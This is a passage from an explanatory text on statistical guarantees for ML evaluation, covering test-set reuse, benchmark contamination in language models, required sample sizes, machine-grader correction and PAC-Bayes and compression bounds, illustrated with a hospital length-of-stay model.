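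Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, while sampling error was at most about one point. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the best models lost the least on CIFAR-10. The top model there fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If developers had mainly been overfitting to the old images, the newest models would have lost the most. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to a distribution shift toward slightly harder images, but acknowledge that they could not rule out a form of overfitting that inflates all the scores equally.

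Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because a random split usually decides which cases are public and which are private. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, the busiest of which had over 35,000 entries. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points and as likely to be negative as positive. Five had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or not split properly at random. One had a public set of only 90 cases, and another had about 4,000 cases from only seven people.

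Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting among the top 10% of entries, typically less than one point. They suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set that people will reuse. They did not study competitions to predict quantities, and they ask whether overfitting is worse there, so the hospital can take less reassurance from these results about its average error in days.

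Several things probably protected the rankings:

- **The test sets were large.** With 50,000 ImageNet images, Mania and colleagues calculate that the plain union bound covers about 257,000 fixed models with 75.6% accuracy, to within one point.
- **The models made similar mistakes.** Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. An unusually easy sample of images therefore raised all the scores together and changed the ranking little. Taking the similarity into account allowed about four times as many models within the same one-point margin.
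- **Researchers built on clear improvements.** Blum and Hardt point out that someone who ignores small fluctuations and builds only on models well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder.

Nobody knows how much each of these contributed. None of them would have stopped the majority-vote attack on exact scores, so the 2019 findings describe how people behaved rather than what a reused test set guarantees. Those findings also concern models whose developers did not train on the test labels.

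### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists routes including copies of the benchmark files, blog posts that discuss the questions, training sets with similar exercises, and deliberate inclusion. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations.

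A union bound cannot correct for contamination, because a model that has memorised the test answers can have zero test error whatever its true error is. The nearest-neighbour rule can likewise have zero error on its own training cases.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of test-set leakage from four public base models, which are trained to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and the reference answer, neither of which was in its input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval (programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of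 HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recomputed the scores, marking every leaked item wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. Even if the test found every leak, ERNIE's score without leaks could be anywhere between 68.6 and 85.2. All three rivals' scores fall within that range, so we can't tell from these benchmarks whether ERNIE is the best or worst of the four.

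The evidence for models that work as agents is less direct. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one case, the researchers asked it to list its instructions for writing a four-part harmony, and it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task specified none. On 89 programming tasks with small changes to the requirements or starting code, its success rate was 68%, compared with 84% on the originals. The changed tasks may be harder, so this drop alone does not prove that the model had seen the originals.

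Finding a test item in the training data does not show how much the item raised the score. Singh (2026) measured this effect in a controlled experiment, *LeakScale*, using 2,048 multiple-choice programming tasks. The correct answer to each task depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two versions of the model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had one version that had seen its fact and one that had not. Accuracy without the fact was about 25%, the same as guessing. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the questions.

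The experiment shows that rewording a leaked question doesn't remove the advantage. The size of the effect is specific to the set-up, in which each fact appeared 64 times in training and general ability didn't help, so it can't serve as a standard correction for real benchmarks. In a less artificial case, *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports that deliberately adding complete test sets late in training had a substantial effect on the final scores.

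Testers who don't control the training data can avoid the problem by using cases that did not exist when training ended. If the hospital buys a language model to predict lengths of stay, it should test the model on patients admitted after the developer delivered the final version. Their records and outcomes cannot have been in the training data.

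## How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

Fresh test cases avoid the problems of reuse and contamination, but labelling them can be expensive. A company testing a medical chatbot, for example, may have to pay doctors to check every answer. Before collecting labels, a tester can solve a bound for n, the number of cases a given margin requires.

### From a margin to a number of cases

Setting Hoeffding's margin, B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), equal to a target t and solving for n gives

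n = B²·ln(1/δ)/(2t²).

For right-or-wrong predictions, B = 1. The table compares this number of labelled cases, which is enough for any test result, with the number the exact binomial bound requires if the test error is 5% or zero. If the test error is zero, the bound equals the margin.

| Margin | Confidence | Hoeffding, any test error | Exact, test error 5% | Exact, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
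| 5 points | 95% | 600 | 120 | 59 |
| 5 points | 99% | 922 | 200 | 90 |
| 1 point | 95% | 14,979 | about 1,600 | 299 |
| 1 point | 99% | 23,026 | about 3,000 | 459 |
| 0.1 points | 95% | 1.5 million | about 131,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.1 points | 99% | 2.3 million | about 262,000 | 4,603 |

In general, a margin ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many cases, because the standard deviation of an average shrinks as 1/√n. If the model makes no errors on the test set, it takes only ten times as many. When the true error rate R is small, the variance of a right-or-wrong loss is close to R, so the test error has a standard deviation of about √(R/n). To distinguish R from zero, this standard deviation must be no larger than about R, so n must be at least about 1/R, rather than 1/R².

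To bound the model's average error with a margin of half a day, the hospital needs 5,393 patients if it uses Hoeffding's inequality. With Gaffke's bound, it needs only about 250 if the errors vary as they did in the earlier test. The hospital has to guess that variation in advance, perhaps from development data. A wrong guess can make the margin wider than planned, but the bound is still valid.

A tester who needs the bound to fall below a threshold should also allow for an unlucky sample. Suppose the model's true rate of errors above 5 days is 5%, and the hospital wants a 95% bound below 8%. With 250 patients, the exact bound has only about an even chance of falling below 8%. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 620 patients.

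### Very rare failures

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p test cases with no failures. If one case fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7/p. A system whose true failure rate is below p can easily fail this test. The chance of no failures in 3/p cases is only 22% if the true rate is half of p, and 74% if it is a tenth of p.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.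 Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

These times depend heavily on fleet size. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, accepts the calculation but questions limiting the fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in under six months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. However, a fleet that large would probably already be carrying the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before release. The miles also count towards a single guarantee only if the software stays the same throughout.

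No fleet could log enough hours to demonstrate the reliability required of aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running.

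Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability that the system will survive a future period. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and start from a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The system survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the posterior gives

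P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. It must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failing to have an even chance of doing so for another 10⁹.

A more optimistic prior shortens the test, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. In one of their examples, the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. With one prior that is just strong enough to meet this requirement, the test raises the chance only from 45.8% to 50%.

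### What prior evidence has to carry

Engineers usually have some evidence before a test, such as design reviews, proofs or a record of similar products. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results without requiring a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only part of it, such as "before testing, I am at least 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

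Let θ be the stated prior confidence, and suppose the tester wants to show that the rate is at most p, where p is above ε. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that the rate is at most p ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this to driverless cars. Here p is the human death rate and ε is a tenth of it.

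| Prior confidence that the cars are at least ten times as safe as human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that they are no worse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | none |

Prior evidence can replace much of the testing only if it is nearly sufficient by itself. With a prior confidence of 50%, the cars need more than the 275 million miles that the ordinary calculation requires. To need only 20 million miles, the engineers must already be 94% confident of a claim much stronger than the one they want to prove.

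The method is more useful when the claim covers a period about as long as the test. Suppose the prior evidence gives a 90% probability that the software has no fault that could cause the failure. After any number of failure-free hours, the least favourable prior gives a 97.4% chance of running for that many more hours without failure, compared with 50% in the formula above. For much longer periods, the guaranteed probability falls towards 90%.

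*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, argues that proofs and good engineering practice are evidence of this "probability of perfection", not of any particular failure rate. It is difficult to justify a number for that probability. If all ten earlier projects using the same method succeeded, a uniform prior gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success (about 92%), assuming it resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false. Nobody can claim perfection for a model that predicts lengths of stay, so its prior evidence must support a specific low rate of serious errors.

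They also deny proposing a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers make much longer simulated tests feasible, but the result then depends more on whether the simulator is realistic and the program that judges each outcome is correct.

### Equal averages, different risks

A bound on the average error gives little information about rare severe errors. Suppose one model is wrong by 2.4 days for every patient, and another is wrong by 2 days for 69 of 70 patients and by 30 days for the other. Both have a mean absolute error of 2.4 days. If the hospital can cope with errors of 2 or 3 days but not of 30, the second model is much worse.

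An upper bound on the mean error implies only a weak limit on severe errors. By Markov's inequality, a mean of at most 2.75 days allows up to 9.2% of patients to have a 30-day error. Counting such errors directly gives a much tighter limit. If six of 400 test patients have a 30-day error, which is about the number to expect from the second model, the exact 95% upper bound on the frequency of these errors is 2.9%.

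An error that affects one patient in 10,000 is harder to rule out. Even a 30-day error at that rate adds only 0.003 days to the mean, far less than any margin the hospital could achieve. To show that such errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the hospital would have to test about 30,000 patients without finding one. It therefore has to decide which errors it considers severe, and how rare they must be, before it chooses the size of the test.

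### Sampling by group and repeating runs

Stratified sampling draws a fixed number of cases from each of several groups and weights the group averages by the groups' shares of the population. If group h has share W_h, standard deviation σ_h and n_h test cases, the variance of the weighted average is

Σ W_h²·σ_h²/n_h.

Sampling each group in proportion to its size removes the differences between group means from the variance of the estimated error. Suppose again that a quarter of the hospital's patients are over 80, with a mean error of 3.9 days, and the others have a mean error of 1.9 days. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.75 of the total variance of 9, so sampling this way reduces the number of labels needed by only 8%.

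Taking more cases from the more variable group reduces the total needed further. The best allocation makes the number of cases from each group, n_h, proportional to W_h·σ_h, the group's share of the population times its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 4.5 days for patients over 80 and 2.06 for the others, the older patients should make up 42% of the test set. About 317 patients chosen this way would give the hospital the same precision as 400 drawn at random from all patients.

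These savings apply to the normal approximation and other margins that use the variance within groups. With proportional sampling, Hoeffding's margin stays at 1.84 days, and Gaffke's theorem does not cover the overall average when the group means differ. Using many groups also makes the variances harder to estimate, and a group with only one case provides hardly any information about the variation within it.

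A similar trade-off arises when a language model can give different answers to the same question. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. In their main example, the goal is to estimate the average score over 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each. One run per task would give the exact score if repeated runs always agreed, but the tester has to repeat some tasks to check whether they do. With a budget of 1,100 outputs, their method therefore runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. The fewer disagreements there are between first and second runs, the smaller the allowance for error from the skipped runs.

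On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals than random sampling of the 4,400 runs for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. The intervals cover only the average over the planned runs, so a claim about a wider population of tasks would need an additional margin.

### Correcting a machine grader with human labels

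Many developers use one language model to grade another because human grading is expensive. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, without correction, these grades can rank models in exactly the reverse of their true order. This happens when an older model's answers serve as the key for several newer models, and each newer model is right wherever the older one is. The better a newer model is, the more often it disagrees with the key, and the lower its grade.

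Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's bias with a small number of human labels. People label n random cases, and the machine grades those and N others. The estimate of the error rate is

human error rate on the n cases + λ × (machine error rate on the N cases − machine error rate on the n cases).

The term in brackets averages zero whatever the grader's bias, so for any λ fixed in advance the estimate is unbiased. The first version of the method used λ = 1. The value that minimises the variance is

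λ = Cov(s, g)/((1 + n/N)·Var(g)),

where s is the human label and g the machine's, each 1 for wrong and 0 for right.

Suppose doctors check 400 chatbot answers and find 20 wrong. A machine grader marks 15 of those 20 as wrong, along with 15 correct answers. It therefore marks 7.5% of the 400 as wrong, and it marks 8% of another 10,000 answers as wrong. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 5% + 8% − 7.5% = 5.5%. The machine grades make this estimate less precise, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points compared with 1.09 for the human labels alone. The best λ, about 0.47, gives an estimate of 5.2% with a standard deviation of 0.89 points, which is about the precision of 600 human labels.

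More machine grading would hardly help. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with such random samples of right-or-wrong grades, no unbiased estimator can be more precise than 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels would be alone, where ρ is the correlation between s and g. In the chatbot example ρ² is 0.35, so even with unlimited machine grading, the 400 labels would be only as precise as about 610 labels alone.

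Their main result is that the factor cannot exceed 2 if the grader makes mistakes at least as often as the model it grades (and is right at least half the time). The usual case, in which the grades correlate positively with the truth, has a short proof. The grader's mistakes are the wrong answers it misses and the correct answers it marks as wrong. If these together are at least as numerous as the model's wrong answers, then the false alarms must be at least as numerous as the wrong answers it catches. So at most half of the answers it marks as wrong really are wrong. Let v be this fraction, c the fraction of wrong answers it catches, e the model's error rate and m the share of answers it marks as wrong. Then

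ρ² = [(v − e)/(1 − e)]·[(c − m)/(1 − m)] ≤ v·c ≤ 1/2.

In the chatbot example, both the grader and the model are right 95% of the time, so the limit applies despite the high agreement with the doctors.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated how much real graders could reduce the number of labels needed on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong grades, the largest possible reduction exceeded a factor of 2 only when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Letting the grader express uncertainty increased the reduction somewhat. Larger reductions are possible when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A grader that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 20. The limit therefore matters most for new models that are at least as good as any available grader.

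*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's true and false positive rates into the estimate. The usual margins for prediction-powered estimates rely on the normal approximation. To get a finite-sample guarantee, a tester can fix λ in advance, apply a bound for bounded losses to s − λg on the human-labelled cases, and bound the machine average separately.

Another way to save labels is to let models supply some of them. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends easy cases to a cheap model, harder ones to a stronger model and the hardest to people. It sets the cut-offs so that an upper confidence bound on the labelling error stays below a limit. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this reduced labelling costs by 79% while keeping the error below 5%. Labels of that quality are poorly suited to certifying a good model, because if 5% of them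 are wrong, the bound on the model's error rate can rise by 5 percentage points.

### Choosing cases as the test proceeds

*CELEUS*, the method for testing language models on part of a pool, starts with a predicted loss for each of the N cases in the pool. At each step, it picks an unlabelled case i with probability q_i and computes

(known losses so far + predicted losses for the rest)/N + (actual loss of i − predicted loss of i)/(N·q_i).

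Dividing by q_i compensates for picking some cases more often than others, so the estimate's expected value is the true average loss over the pool, however poor the predictions are. Suppose the predicted losses for 1,000 cases average 0.06, and the first case picked has a predicted loss of 0.3 and a selection probability of 0.004. The estimate is 0.06 + 0.7/4 = 0.235 if the model gets the case wrong and 0.06 − 0.3/4 = −0.015 if it gets it right. Single estimates are very noisy, but a confidence sequence based on betting combines them into an interval.

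The variance would be lowest if q_i were proportional to the size of the prediction's error for case i. Nobody knows these errors before labelling, so *CELEUS* uses estimates of uncertainty instead. Poor estimates widen the interval but don't invalidate it. *CELEUS* contrasts this with Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same results to group cases and to compute its interval. In a simulation, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the test stopped.

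For a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide, *CELEUS* needed a median of 3,242 labels on MMLU, compared with 5,110 for a version with neither predictions nor selective sampling. Together, those two features reduced the number of labels by a factor of about 1.6 on MMLU, and by factors of 1.2 and 1.4 on two other benchmarks.

However, all of these methods let the tester check the interval after every label and stop at any time. A tester who fixes n in advance can use the exact binomial interval on a random sample, and about 1,600 right-or-wrong cases are then always enough for the same width and confidence. Adaptive selection is worth using when good predictions or stopping early save more labels than continuous checking adds, and they did not save that many for this target on these benchmarks.

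## Bounds computed from the training data

The hospital can't train the model on labels it sets aside for testing. This hardly matters with thousands of labels, but with 30 it may make the model noticeably worse. A training-set bound avoids that loss by using the same cases to train the model and to bound its true error.

As the nearest-neighbour example showed, training errors are not independent draws with mean R, so the bound has to hold at once for every model that training could have returned. This requires a wider margin, which grows with the number or flexibility of the possible models.

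Suppose the hospital has the records of 10,000 past patients and wants to predict whether a new patient will stay longer than a week. It trains a model on all 10,000 records, and the model is wrong for 5% of them. If it had instead trained on 8,000 and found the same 5% error on the other 2,000, the exact 95% test-set bound would be 5.9%.

### Counting the possible models

If training must return one of M models, and somebody listed those models before seeing the data, the union bound is enough. It divides δ by M, as it did for several models tested on the same patients. Combined with the relative-entropy bound, it gives

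KL(training error ‖ R) ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n.

Any model stored on a computer is one of a finite number of possible models. A linear rule with 21 coefficients of 16 bits each takes up 336 bits, so there are 2^336 such rules. The natural logarithm of that number is only 233, which gives the hospital a bound of 11.2%. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes up 16 million bits, so its bound is a vacuous 100%.

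The prompts given to a language model also form a finite list. There are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. If someone searches them for the best one and it is wrong on 5% of the examples, the bound on its error is about 11% with 10,000 examples and 93% with 100. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the large number of possible prompts as a reason such bounds can be vacuous on small samples.

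The Occam's razor bound allows δ to be divided unequally among the models. It gives each model h a share P(h) of δ, fixed before anyone sees the data, and replaces ln M with ln(1/P(h)). A common choice gives larger shares to models with shorter descriptions, so that this term is b·ln 2 for a model that compresses to b bits. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) calls the Occam's razor bound the tightest training-set bound and notes Langford's proof that nobody can improve it without further information.

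### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Many of the 2^336 linear rules make identical predictions for all 10,000 patients, so it is wasteful to count them separately. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. For linear rules with 21 coefficients, d is 21. Such a class can label n cases in at most (en/d)^d different ways when n is at least d, which leads to the bound

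R ≤ training error + √(2d·ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the linear rule, this bound is 23.6%. It is higher than the bound from counting bits because it uses cruder inequalities and also covers coefficients of unlimited precision. A network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension far above 10,000, so its bound is vacuous.

Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the actual patients. Replace their labels with coin flips and find the model in the class that matches the most flips. If the best model matches a share a of them on average, the complexity is 2a − 1. The bound is

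R ≤ training error + complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

If the best linear rule matches 53% of the flips, the complexity is 0.06 and the bound is 15.1%. Large networks can often memorise random labels completely. Their complexity is then 1, and the bound is vacuous again.

Both measures describe the whole class of models, so a network that has learned a real pattern gets the same useless margin as one that has memorised its training set.

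### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") get looser the further training moves from a starting point. The starting point is the prior, P, a probability distribution over models chosen before anyone sees the training data. The posterior, Q, is another distribution over models, and it may depend on the data in any way. To make a prediction, the hospital draws a model at random from Q and uses it. The bound is an upper limit on R(Q), the average true error of models drawn from Q.

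The prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs, and the posterior doesn't have to come from Bayes' theorem. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not invalid.

The distance between the two is their relative entropy, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

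KL(training error of Q ‖ R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that covers this bound and many related ones. For the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, the proof goes as follows.

1. For any fixed model, let k be the relative entropy between its training error and its true error. Averaged over training sets, e^(nk) is at most 2√n.
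2. The same is true on average over models drawn from the prior. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training set is one for which the prior average of e^(nk) is at most 2√n/δ.
3. For any posterior, the average of nk under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the prior average of e^(nk).
4. Relative entropy is convex, so the relative entropy between the average training error and the average true error is at most the average of k.

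The only random event is in step 2, and it doesn't involve Q, so the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, including one chosen to minimize the bound.

For a neural network, a common choice is to add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The prior is centred on weights fixed in advance and the posterior on the trained weights. KL(Q‖P) is then the sum of the squared changes in the weights, divided by 2σ². If a million weights change by 0.02σ each and the noisy network still has a training error of 5%, KL(Q‖P) is 200 and the bound is 10.7%. If the weights change by 0.1σ each instead, KL(Q‖P) is 5,000 and the bound is 50%, no better than guessing. The number of weights affects the bound only through the total squared change, so a very large network can have a useful bound if its weights stay close to the centre of the prior or if it stays accurate when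 a lot of noise is added.

Here are the hospital's 95% bounds for a training error of 5% on 10,000 patients. The PAC-Bayes figures assume a relative entropy of 50 for the linear rule and 200 for the network.

| Bound | Linear rule, 21 coefficients | Network, a million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over 16-bit weights | 11.2% | vacuous |
| VC dimension | 23.6% | vacuous |
| Rademacher complexity | 15.1% | vacuous |
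| PAC-Bayes-kl | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| Exact test-set bound, 5% error on 2,000 held-out patients | 5.9% | 5.9% |

PAC-Bayes can certify a posterior that is much better than its prior. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) gives an example in which models drawn from the prior have an average true error of 25% and PAC-Bayes guarantees a lower error for the posterior, which no test of the prior alone could do.

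### Which bound is tighter with 30 to 60 cases

Training-set bounds should be most competitive with test-set bounds when labels are scarce, because holding some out does the most harm then. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks in which a model had to separate two classes of points on a line. To see how tight each kind of bound could be in principle, they optimised a separate learning method for each on 80,000 practice tasks. They then compared the average 90% bounds on 1,024 new tasks, with 30 or 60 data points per task.

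The best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the data to form the prior and all of it to form the posterior, were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. But the exact binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing, was tighter still.

At that split, however, the model evaluated with the binomial bound had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes model. Someone with 30 labelled cases who wants the lowest guaranteed error should therefore hold some out, while someone who wants the lowest actual error may do better to train on all of them. The experiments used simple one-dimensional problems and methods tuned to them, so the results may not carry over to real data.

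Foong and colleagues trace the disadvantage to two causes. The first is the factor 2√n. With 30 cases, no training errors and a posterior equal to the prior, it raises the 90% bound from 7.4% to 14.5%. Seldin explains that the bound for a single fixed model avoids this factor through a direct derivation, which doesn't combine with PAC-Bayes. The second is that, when the posterior equals the prior, the bound would only match the Chernoff bound even without the factor. Foong and colleagues prove that no choice within the standard proof method can reach the binomial bound in that case, and they leave finding another method as an open problem.

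Guan and colleagues later removed the factor, but only for a finite list of models with a uniform prior. In that case their result is the earlier Occam's razor bound, which still uses the Chernoff form.

### Models that depend on a few training cases

A sample-compression bound applies if a small part of the training set is enough to reproduce the trained model. Support vector machines have this property, because only the cases nearest the boundary between the classes determine the trained model. The bound doesn't need a prior over models.

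Pick-to-Learn gives other models the same property. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the method starts with an initial model and an empty list of selected cases. It adds the training case with the largest loss to the list, retrains the model on the list alone, and repeats these steps until the model makes no errors on the cases outside the list.

Suppose the hospital's list has reached 500 of the 10,000 patients when this happens. If the hospital had picked those 500 at random, the other 9,500 would be an ordinary test set, and no errors would give a 95% bound of 0.03%. But Pick-to-Learn used their outcomes to decide whom to add. The bound that allows for this, for n training cases and a list of k, is the error rate p that solves

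n·p·P(exactly k errors)/P(more than k errors) = δ,

where both probabilities are binomial, for n cases with error rate p. For the hospital, p is 5.7%.

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that this formula is the best possible under its assumption that removing unselected cases never changes the selection. They constructed examples in which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ. A smaller bound would therefore require knowing more about the method or the data.

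### Bounds for large networks and language models

Most bounds that give useful numbers for large networks apply to an altered version of the network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that earlier bounds cover networks with random weights, or compressed copies with fewer bits per weight, and may not hold for the original network.

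Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way round this. They train a second model, a surrogate, for which a good bound is available. The original network can be wrong only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Fresh unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate the disagreement rate, and the exact binomial bound applies to it. The table shows the average 99% bounds for two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for CIFAR-10. The last row is the exact test-set bound for the same test error on 10,000 untouched images.

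| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Bound from the size of the weights | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Bound from a partition of the inputs | 87% | 91% |
| Surrogate from Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57% |
| Surrogate from model compression | 3.5% | 35% |
| Surrogate from PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset, with a test-set bound | 1.8% | 17% |
| Exact test-set bound on the network itself | 0.7% | 6.4% |

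The best surrogate was the one with a test-set bound, and testing the network directly would have given a much lower bound than any surrogate. The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 was also close to a test-set method. Bazinet and colleagues trained its prior on 60% or 70% of the training data. The relative entropy between posterior and prior was only 1.6, which means the remaining data hardly changed the model and served mostly to test it.

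The same approach gave mixed results for two language models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The maximum possible loss was 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss of 0.010, but its bound was 0.152.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, bound a network's error using the features in its last hidden layer. They train copies of the network with part of the data left out, and classify each left-out case by the labels of the training cases with the most similar features. The bound is the sum of three rates: how often this nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong, how often it disagrees with the copy, and how often the copy disagrees with the full network on unlabelled inputs. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the bound was 8.0 percentage points above the test error. For another, the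 bound was 12.4%.

The nearest-neighbour step is not needed to obtain a bound. The left-out cases are a valid test set for the copy, so a direct bound on the copy's error could replace the first two terms and would never be higher than their sum. The step is useful for diagnosis, because it shows whether errors come from the features or from how the network uses them. The paper's lowest bounds, such as 1.4% beside an error of 0.9% on CIFAR-10, are ordinary test-set bounds for nearest-neighbour classifiers built on features learned elsewhere.

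Bounds for language models that generate text mostly depend on compression. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This gave non-vacuous bounds for compressed models as large as LLaMA2-70B, whereas earlier bounds had been vacuous at a billion weights. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the measured loss of Gemma-2B is 6.4 bits per token and the bound is 13.6, while random guessing would score 18.0. For GPT-2 Small, the loss is 7.4 and the bound is 14.8, only slightly better than the 15.6 for random guessing.

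Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a language model with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The base model is fixed in advance, so only the change made by fine-tuning needs a short description. They first fine-tuned a teacher model in the usual way, then trained a student model to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and finally rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. By their formula, with their 456,285 mathematics problems, a change that takes 5,000 bits to describe loosens the bound by about 7 percentage points.

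In four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning improved the model in a general way. However, Zhu and colleagues estimated the student's accuracy on 4,096 sampled training prompts. If they had kept that many prompts out of training, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a tighter margin of 1.9 points, and the guarantee would also have applied to the teacher, which was more accurate than the student.

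*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) likewise describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

### What training-set bounds explain

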